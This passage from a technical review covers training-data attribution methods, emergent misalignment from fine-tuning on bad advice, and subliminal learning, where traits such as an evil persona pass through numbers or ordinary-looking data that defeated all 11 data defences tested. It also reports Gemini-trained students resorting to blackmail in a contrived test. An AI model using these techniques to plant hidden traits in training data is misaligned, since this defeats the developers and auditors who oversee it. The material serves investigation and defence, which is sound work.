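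Two other methods follow the training run, so they don't need to assume that it reached a minimum. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. MAGIC, introduced by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), differentiates through the whole run, from the final behaviour back to the weight of every example. This requires the model's state at every step, but instead of storing every state, the method saves a few checkpoints and re-runs the steps between them (*GUILD*, 2026). A single pass is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

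| Method | Main assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Training ended near a minimum, and links between layers don't matter | A curvature estimate and a gradient for every training example |
| TracIn | Training used plain gradient descent, and later steps don't alter an example's effect | A gradient for every training example at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | The model is nearly linear around its final parameters, and the projection keeps what matters | A gradient for every training example, but little storage |
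| Datamodels | The effects of examples add up | A large number of retrained models |
| SOURCE | Curvature and gradients are constant within each segment | A curvature estimate for each of several checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Training is repeatable and smooth, and the effects of examples add up | Roughly another training run for each behaviour |

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC's main calculation as requiring about as much computation as training. A training procedure is "smooth" if doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth, although modified versions often are.

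### How well the predictions match retraining

The usual test of these methods is to retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and compare the results with the predictions. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Bergson*, a software library from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and compared predicted with actual losses on 50 test passages. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, a method for very large datasets that also compresses gradients.

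Ilyas and Engstrom found a similar gap on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. When they removed random sets of 1% of its instruction-tuning data, MAGIC's predictions correlated with the actual losses at 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC's scores are this high partly because the method has a narrower task. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random seed and the data order, so MAGIC predicts what one particular training run would have produced with different data. A developer who plans to train again usually wants to know what a typical new run would do. To predict that, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the influence estimates over several seeds, which multiplies the computation required.

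MAGIC and SOURCE both need a record of the training run, so outsiders working with widely used open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen can apply them only to their own fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens containing biosecurity material and applied MAGIC to that run. Retraining without the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% were removed.

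A method with a low correlation on random subsets can still be useful for an investigation. Random subsets contain a similar mix of examples, so the differences between them are small and hard to predict. An investigator instead removes the examples at the top of the ranking, which should make a larger difference.

### Which examples of bad advice matter most

In another EleutherAI study, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or whether a child who may have swallowed a button battery needs help. Another model scored ten answers to each question from 0 to 9 for how well they fit human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned.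 More than 95% of answers were aligned before fine-tuning, and about 45% were misaligned afterwards.

To compute influence scores, Paulo and colleagues needed a φ for misalignment. They took the fine-tuned model's answers and weighted the gradient of each by how far the answer's score was from the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count in opposite directions, and whatever they have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out. The researchers combined the resulting gradient with the training gradients using EK-FAC and, separately, cosine similarity.

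The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and retrained the model. They ran each condition 12 times, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
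| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

All five reduced datasets are the same size, so the gap of nearly 15 points between removing the most and least influential fifths must come from which examples are missing. The 5-point fall by itself is less certain. If runs varied with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, as in the previous section's invented example, 12 runs of each version would give a 95% interval for the fall of about 4 points either way. But the same ordering appeared with bad advice about cars and education, and in ten other models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

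A model trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned. These examples seem to have a weaker effect, so removing them leaves a dataset with a higher concentration of strong ones. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into tenths by influence and trained on one tenth at a time, the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential gave one about 20 points below. The rate also mostly rose with influence across the tenths in between, so the scores are informative beyond a few extreme cases.

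Some of this difference may not be specific to broad misalignment. Training on only the least influential fifth also reduced bad advice on the original subject, from about 95% of answers to slightly under 80%. High scores may therefore partly reflect how strongly an example teaches the model to give bad advice of any kind.

Paulo and colleagues used the same questions to compute the scores and to test the models, so they also checked whether their result was circular. Scores based on only half of the questions predicted misalignment on the full set about as well.

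### Comparison with a harmfulness classifier

WildGuard, the comparison in the table, is a model that classifies requests and answers as harmful or safe. It labelled all the bad advice as harmful, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by the probabilities behind its labels. WildGuard's developers did not design these probabilities for fine distinctions between harmful examples, and a better classifier might outperform it.

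They also gave WildGuard an easier task by making half of the advice good. It separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard ranked highest, so detecting bad examples is evidently not enough to identify which of them matter most.

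This result doesn't contradict Rosser and Lee's experiment, described earlier, in which a language model acting as judge did far better than a gradient method. Rosser and Lee removed half of their data, enough to take out every harmful example, and a good judge could find nearly all of them. Ranking examples by influence is more useful when an investigator can remove only some of the harmful data, or when all of it looks equally bad.

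### Different models, different influential examples

All the models that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned on the same data, but not because of the same examples. The rank correlation of influence scores between models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some pairs of models had negative correlations for career and education advice. The correlation between different seeds of the same model was 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation accounts for only part of the disagreement between models.

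Retraining confirmed this. Scores from Qwen and Llama models helped to choose which data to remove for Olmo, but generally less well than Olmo's own scores. The same was true when Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was retrained. Scores from the same family of models didn't clearly transfer better than scores from other families. An investigator who computes scores on a small stand-in model may therefore miss some of the examples that matter for the real one.

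### What the influential examples have in common

Paulo and colleagues couldn't find out why some examples have more influence than others. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it were even less useful.

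The ten most and ten least influential examples of career advice show how hard it is to tell why an example is influential by reading it. One near the top advises a customer service representative to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One near the bottom recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Advice to skip formal education and just get started appears in both lists, for digital marketing in the top ten and for urban farming in the bottom ten, so the difference isn't simply that absurd advice is influential and merely unhelpful advice is not. A reader who saw only the top ten would probably settle on an explanation that the bottom ten contradict.

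### Scoring data against an internal direction

Gradients from a single answer also capture features unrelated to the behaviour of interest. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a fine-tuned model recommends violent revenge but also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech law. When they grouped the training data by concept, influence functions ranked groups such as legal terms, tax relief and food as the most influential.

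Their remedy keeps the influence formula but changes φ. Let *h* be the model's activations at some layer while it processes a test input, and let *v* be a direction that represents a concept, such as an "evil" persona. Concept Influence sets

φ(θ) = *v*·*h*(θ),

so an example scores highly if training on it would push the activations further along *v*. For the revenge answer, the leading groups were now about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

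The method still needs H and a gradient for every training example. Projection methods are simpler. They run the training example through the model and measure how far its activations lie along *v*:

- Vector Filter: *v*·*h*(*x*, *y*)
- Projection Difference: *v*·[*h*(*x*, *y*) − *h*(*x*, *ŷ*)]

Here *x* is the training prompt, *y* is the training answer and *ŷ* is the answer the model would give before fine-tuning. The subtraction matters because training on an answer the model would have given anyway should change little. Kowal and colleagues derive both methods as rough approximations to Concept Influence. Among other simplifications, the derivation replaces H with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. For 1,000 training examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference took 142 and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to invert H.

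Kowal and colleagues ran retraining tests on four datasets that mixed good and bad examples, and found that Concept Influence separated the two better than ordinary influence functions did. The projection methods were competitive when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with misaligned opinions or bad medical advice, but much less reliable when it didn't. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples when they were incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems.

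Results on real data were different. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of them toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Vector Filter, the simplest method, gave the best result. Training on only the 5% of the data that it ranked safest gave an instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. All of these evil scores are low, so this is weaker evidence about the methods than the tests with deliberately harmful data. Toxic conversations may also be an easy case for Vector Filter because they openly resemble the behaviour.

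All three methods require a direction for the concept before the search begins. They suit an investigator who can already describe the behaviour and wants to know which data encourage it. If a behaviour has several causes, or the direction also responds to something else, the ranking will mix together the examples related to each.

### Irrelevant tokens and repeated facts

To find out why attribution fails, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark called CATT from invented facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects. Because the facts exist nowhere else, the model could have learned them only from those documents. They measure each attribution method by its recall. If 50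 documents state a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that appear in the method's top 50.

When only one document stated each function's value, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents for each fact, recall fell below 0.1 for TRAK and to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding documents worded like the test questions but about other functions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25, the word-matching formula, did well throughout because the function names and rule attributes are distinctive.

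Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to dilution. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the standard score averages over all of them, so irrelevant tokens swamp the signal. The usual training loss makes this worse. For a token to which the model gives probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

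∇(loss) = (1 − *p*) · ∇(negative log-odds).

If the model has learned a fact well and gives the crucial token a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. An unrelated token with a probability of 0.5 has a factor of 0.5, 50 times larger. So the tokens the model has learned best can contribute least to the score.

Researchers tried using the log-odds gradient and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distracting documents, a plain gradient product had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top tokens raised recall to 0.30, changing the gradient raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. On a separate benchmark of real facts, they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Using the log-odds gradient in TRAK increased the resulting fall in accuracy from 8% to 40%, which suggests that it was finding documents the model had depended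 on. Selecting the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark.

Some of the decline in recall may not be an error. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change the model very little, so a low score for each could be correct. CATT also tests only single-token answers. Evidence of a habit such as overconfidence is probably spread across a whole answer, so keeping only ten tokens might discard much of it.

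### Errors from the optimiser and the length of training

Many methods that follow the training run assume that it used plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that carries over information from earlier steps and scales the step for each parameter separately. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error by removing an example from a single training step, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the true effect with the estimate.

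Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at one learning rate. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest reported learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. Most of the remaining error came from the same straight-line extrapolation that predicts −1.5 instead of −2 in the four-number example. This error is larger at high learning rates because each step is larger, and it accumulates over the steps after the removal.

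Estimates are therefore least reliable for examples the model saw early in a long run. Deng and colleagues also derive a formula to predict which estimates are likely to be wrong. It needs no retraining, and its results correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89. MAGIC avoids the mismatch by differentiating through the actual optimiser's updates, but it still extrapolates along a straight line.

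### Disagreement between families of methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods belong to four families, which compare gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from a separate model, or words. Rankings from different families had little in common across model families and sizes, so an investigator may not be able to check a method from one family against a method from another.

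Even among gradient-based methods, rankings from plain gradient similarity had almost no correlation, on average, with rankings from a method that uses H. Schoenegger and Roth nevertheless found that they could usually use one method's scores to predict which of two examples the other would rank higher. They suggest this may explain why methods with different rankings often perform similarly in practice.

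The explanation may be less reassuring, because their test fits a separate prediction rule for each test answer, and the rule can use a high score from one method to predict a low score from the other. Good predictions with no average correlation would then mean the two rankings agree for some answers and are roughly reversed for others. Paulo and colleagues, who combined hundreds of answers into one φ, found that EK-FAC and cosine similarity gave similar results after retraining. Averaging over many examples of a behaviour may be safer than tracing one answer.

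Agreement between two gradient methods is weak confirmation because they can share the same errors. It is more informative when a gradient method and a word search pick out the same examples. If they pick out different examples, either could be right, and only retraining can show which one is.

### When no single example matters

Some outputs may have no individual source. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Dai and Gifford studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For each generated image, they measured the largest change they could cause by leaving out any one training image, all the images of one person, or all the images by one artist.

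Retraining a generator for every omitted image would have taken far too much computation, so the researchers built each generator from several smaller models trained on different parts of the data. To remove an image's influence completely, they dropped the smaller models trained on it and combined the rest. They arranged the data so that every other image was still in the training data of at least one remaining model.

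Across 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the largest possible change shrank as the training set grew. The same happened when Dai and Gifford left out all the images of a person or by an artist. In a test with purely black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same no matter which single training image they omitted. They also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on small datasets to check that the unusual design was not responsible, and again found smaller changes with more data.

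They suggest this is probably because large datasets repeat the same useful features in many places, so other examples make up for a missing one. If so, the same should happen in language models, although they did not test any. There are exceptions, since even very large image models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. The result doesn't contradict MAGIC's high correlations, because a method can accurately estimate effects that are too small to matter.

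Dai and Gifford's main results concern single images, people and artists, and don't rule out attribution to larger groups. In one experiment, Dai and Gifford divided the data into 96 random groups and found that the effect of omitting a whole group also shrank as the dataset grew. But many similar examples remain after a random group is removed. Few remain if the group contains most of the examples of one pattern, as Tülu 3's 250 denials about inventions do. Removing one of those denials would probably change very little, but removing more of them made the model less likely to deny true inventions. When the top scores in a ranking are small and close together, an investigator should therefore look for a feature that the top-ranked examples share and test them as a group.

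## When the responsible pattern cannot be read in the data

Searching the top-ranked examples for a shared feature works only if someone can recognise that feature. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a language model can acquire another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers generated by that other model. They called it subliminal learning when a trait passes from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it.

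### A preference passed on through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure:

1. They give a model, the teacher, a system prompt that tells it to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They discard every answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators.
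4. They fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the teacher's system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues then trained it on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. It mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when they used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. The figure reached 97.9% when the system prompt in both called the model ChatGPT. But preferences for many animals don't transfer. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues count successes for only 7 of 18 animals in the original paper's results.

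*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect nearly vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on data from a different model, GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect also vanished when Cloud's team shuffled the numbers within the answers. These controls help to show that the numbers don't contain a message that any model can pick up, and that their order matters as well as how often each one occurs.

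### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start as the same model. Suppose the teacher takes a small training step that gives it a trait, and the student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step can't move it away from the trait, and will usually move it slightly closer.

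An invented model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, shows why. Its preference for owls is 2*u* + *v*, and its number output is *u* − *v*. A training step that increases the teacher's preference raises *u* by 2 and *v* by 1, so the preference rises by 5 and the number output by 1. The student is trained only to match the number output. Gradient descent raises that output by 1 by adding 0.5 to the student's *u* and subtracting 0.5 from its *v*, which also raises its preference for owls by 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is a tenth of the teacher's increase, though the student's training data contained nothing about owls.

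Now suppose the student is a different model, whose number output is *v* − *u*. Training it to match the same numbers would lower *u*, raise *v*, and reduce its liking for owls by 0.5.

In general, let Δ_T be the teacher's change in parameters and let J describe how each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs change by JΔ_T. If the student minimises squared error with learning rate η, its step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, and therefore

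Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The theorem covers only one small step, and the student's gain can be zero. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for recognising digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing.

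The gradients for matching the extra outputs and for recognising digits were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly in the same direction on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the tiny but persistent alignment caused the transfer in this network.

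Transfer can fail even when the teacher and student share a starting point. Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, which also tests ordinary networks, that transfer weakens once the teacher has moved far from that point. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals and had students match only the teachers' outputs on digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion.

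### Linked tokens and diverging teachers

The theorem doesn't identify which numbers carry the preference. Zur and colleagues proposed that particular numbers are linked to particular animals. A language model has many more tokens than internal dimensions to represent them, so raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of others. When the researchers told Qwen to love owls and asked for its favourite animal, the probability of "087" rose along with that of "owl". The link also worked in reverse. Telling Qwen that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

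For most animals, the linked numbers were unusually common in the teacher's data. Zur and colleagues then had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher choose only tokens with a probability of at least 5%, which excludes most linked numbers. Transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%.

Linked tokens can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling the numbers leaves their frequencies unchanged but destroys the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding linked tokens from the training data. Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) explains that several continuations are about equally plausible at these positions, so the system prompt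 can change which one the teacher chooses. According to Nief and colleagues, excluding these positions from training eliminated the effect.

This is the more convincing account of where the signal is, but it gives an investigator little to search for. Finding the positions means running teachers with different preferences on the same text, which requires access to the teacher and some idea of what the preference might be.

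### What the student learns

Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the teacher's system prompt causes in its activations, and the average shift that fine-tuning causes in the student's. The two shifts point in similar directions. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred, even though the teacher still had its system prompt. Resetting the student's activations along its own direction removed more than half of the acquired preference.

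This account helps explain why only some preferences transfer. Blank and colleagues added the direction for each of 16 animals to the original model's activations. The more strongly this made the model prefer an animal, the more the preference for that animal tended to transfer through numbers (correlation 0.75). For four animals, adding the direction had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. The account also fits the failure of preferences to transfer between different models, since the same preference affects number-writing differently in each. The account is incomplete, because adding the student's direction to the original Qwen model did not fully reproduce the preference.

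A student can sometimes recover the teacher's preference from far less data than it normally needs. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the student could change only one direction. When it received the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, it recovered the teacher's direction almost exactly from 500 number sequences. When it received only the tokens sampled from the teacher, it fell well short even with tens of thousands of sequences. In this setting, the extra data mainly averages out the randomness of the sampling.

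Numbers can instil a preference even when no teacher model generated them. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers and estimated how each number influenced the model's favourite animal. They then trained again from the original model, ignoring some of the numbers that pushed against a chosen animal, and shifted the preference towards it. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between random seeds and data orders for the same model, so there is no fixed code to find by studying the numbers alone.

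### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights fixed. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models.

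Later work suggests that these failures came partly from the training settings. *Subliminal Steering* summarises results from Feng (2026), who found transfer at every adapter size after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data, and also when training the whole model on much more data. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, although it clearly depends on how the student is trained.

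Researchers still disagree about other conditions for the effect. Blank and colleagues could not produce it with plain gradient descent, the method the theorem assumes, but others report succeeding after tuning the method. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Blank and colleagues did.

The system prompt also affects how often a trait appears. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with Qwen's default system prompt did so in only 12.9% with no system prompt. An investigator who tests a model without the system prompt from its training could easily miss an acquired trait.

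### How many weak correlations add up

Similar effects can occur in ordinary text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, score existing training examples by how much a trait prompt changes the probability of their answers. For a prompt *p*, an answer *r* and a system prompt *s* that describes the trait, the score is

Δ(*p*, *r*) = log P(*r* | *s*, *p*) − log P(*r* | *p*).

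Suppose a model gives an answer about bicycle repair a probability of 0.0100 normally and 0.0102 when its system prompt says it loves owls. The answer's score is log(0.0102/0.0100), or about 0.02, though nobody who read the answer would connect it with owls.

Logit-linear selection keeps the examples with the highest scores. Aden-Ali and colleagues mainly apply it to preference pairs, where the score is Δ for the preferred answer minus Δ for the rejected one. If the trait prompt raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.3 and the rejected answer's by 0.1, the pair scores 0.2.

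Such small numbers can matter because they add up over many examples. Suppose each selected example pushes the model 0.02 towards the trait and also pushes it by 1, forwards or backwards at random, along some unrelated direction. The total push towards the trait grows in proportion to the number of examples, but the unrelated pushes partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of that number.

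| Examples | Total push towards the trait | Typical total push in the unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 |

In an unselected dataset, many examples push the model slightly away from the trait, which cancels most of the effect of the examples that push toward it. Selecting for the trait removes the examples that push away from it.

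The method assumes that log P(*r* | *s*, *p*) is approximately the dot product of two lists of numbers, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and answer. Adding up the prompt-and-answer lists for all the training answers gives the direction in which fine-tuning pushes the model. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) further assume that different models represent the same prompts and answers in similar ways. If so, examples selected using one model should also affect another.

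Aden-Ali and colleagues found such transfer between model families. They made student models favour particular animals, adopt an evil persona, and answer in Spanish although the preference data contained no Spanish. The selected examples were ordinary ones that already existed, so the pattern came from the selection rule rather than from their writers. Checking each example for tampering would reveal none.

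### Ordinary answers that carry a preference

Draganov and colleagues obtained similar transfer with newly written answers. Their teacher models favoured a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, while giving short answers to everyday requests. Filters then removed answers that seemed to refer to the target. When asked about favourites, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named Reagan 74% of the time after training on the remaining answers, and Qwen3-14B did so 96% of the time. For Catholicism, the figures were 40% and 12%. Models trained on answers from a teacher without the preference scored zero.

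None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues tried on the data reliably stopped the transfer. One was a language model given an exact description of how they had produced the data, and another was a model that paraphrased every answer. They also trained a classifier to sort examples into clean data and four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so a typical example reveals very little by itself.

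Some examples did contain hints. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, a judge flagged an expression of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a shopping reminder that mentioned "bin liners". A careful reader might notice such British phrases, but removing the flagged examples was not enough to prevent the preference. Audits of the trained models sometimes revealed it, so testing a model can expose a preference that people miss when they inspect its data.

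The theorem can't explain transfer between families, because those models have different starting points. The sum of many weak correlations is a better explanation, though Draganov and colleagues' experiments don't establish it. The effect may also be narrower than these results suggest. Ye and colleagues used both methods to build their collection of datasets with side effects, and the methods worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours.

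### Traits that students inherited from Gemini

Developers often train a new model on answers from an existing one, so a similar problem could arise without anybody intending it. In June 2026, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated why filtering such answers often fails to remove unwanted traits. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

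Researchers took the version of Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pretraining only and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, changing only which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model showed date confusion and blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared with the original Olmo answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so the source of these traits must be mostly in the answers. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the answers, so it probably has a different source.

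Next, the researchers looked for smaller groups of answers that affected each trait. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the corresponding trait, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect.

A likely reason is that dropping examples leaves the behaviour unspecified, so the remaining Gemini answers determine it. Replacing the examples shows the student what to do instead, much as adding correct answers about true inventions reduced Tülu 3's false denials. A removal test can therefore fail even when the investigator has found examples that contribute to the behaviour.

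Engels and colleagues consider their results evidence against ordinary subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting points. The students also didn't simply copy their teachers, since they tended to show less date confusion but more blackmail. The answers may contain mild forms of the traits that filters miss, or they may suggest a general character that also has those traits. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and don't know which features of the answers are responsible.

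### Testing a source that nobody can read

An investigator who can't find the pattern by reading or filtering the data can still test whether it is in the answers. The most useful approach is to retrain the model on answers from a different source.

| Test | If the trait disappears | If the trait remains |
|---|---|---|
| Have an unrelated teacher answer the same prompts | The original answers probably carried it | The prompts, the student's pretraining or both teachers may be responsible |
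| Train a different base model on the same answers | Transfer may depend on a shared starting point | Several kinds of model can pick up the signal |
| Have another model rewrite the answers | The exact wording or order probably mattered | The signal may be in the content, or the rewriter may have added it |

Swapping the teacher is usually the clearest test because it leaves the prompts and the amount of data unchanged. The investigator should first check that the new teacher lacks the trait. If the swap removes the trait, repeating it on parts of the dataset can narrow down the source, as it did for Gemini's date confusion.

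Results from changing the base model are harder to interpret because some models are less susceptible to transfer. Blank and colleagues found much weaker transfer in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen, even when teacher and student were the same model. A useful positive control is to give the trait to a copy of the second model, then train the second model on the copy's answers. If this doesn't transfer the trait, a failure with the original data is weak evidence about whether a shared starting point matters.

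Rewriting the data can disrupt a signal that depends on exact wording, but it didn't reliably stop phantom transfer. It can also introduce a new trait, since Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning from text that a teacher had only paraphrased. The safest rewriter is therefore a model from an unrelated family that doesn't have the trait.

These tests require the investigator to know which trait to measure. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that uses the whole dataset to try to recover a prompt describing the hidden trait. SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the trait from preference data chosen by logit-linear selection, with randomly chosen data as a control. The recovered prompt is a candidate description of the trait, which the investigator can test by retraining.

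Researchers also need several independent sets of answers for each version of the data. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the teacher's answers affected transfer much more than the seed for training the student. Training ten students on one set of answers could therefore give a precise result that doesn't hold for another set.

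## How a pattern gets into the training data

Retraining can show that a set of examples causes a behaviour, but not why those examples carry the pattern. Josh Engels and colleagues traced a model's doubts about the year to answers written by Gemini, but this didn't explain why Gemini doubted the date. The explanation matters for the repair, because a developer who deletes the examples but keeps the process that produced them will probably get the same pattern in the next dataset.

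Most known cases involve one or more of five processes:

| Process | How it creates a pattern | Example | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The way people gather inputs varies with the right answer | Copyright tags on horse photographs | Equipment, place and date |
| Labelling | Whoever assigns labels or writes answers has habits | "Nobody" in sentences written to be false | Instructions and the labeller's identity |
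| Joining | Datasets that differ in style also differ in their usual answers | Formal wording in one of Tülu 3's coding datasets | The dataset each example came from |
| Rewards | A score favours something its designers did not mean to favour | Goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors | The scores of individual outputs |
| Reuse | A model's answers carry its habits into another model's training | Date confusion in models trained on Gemini's answers | The model that wrote each answer |

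### A pneumonia detector trained at two hospitals

The pneumonia detector from the first section, which learned to recognise hospitals, shows how several of these processes can combine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Who or what assigned the labels |
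|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | A program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% | A program with handwritten rules |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% | People who read the reports |

Researchers trained an image classifier on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, and kept Indiana's X-rays for testing. The classifier had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

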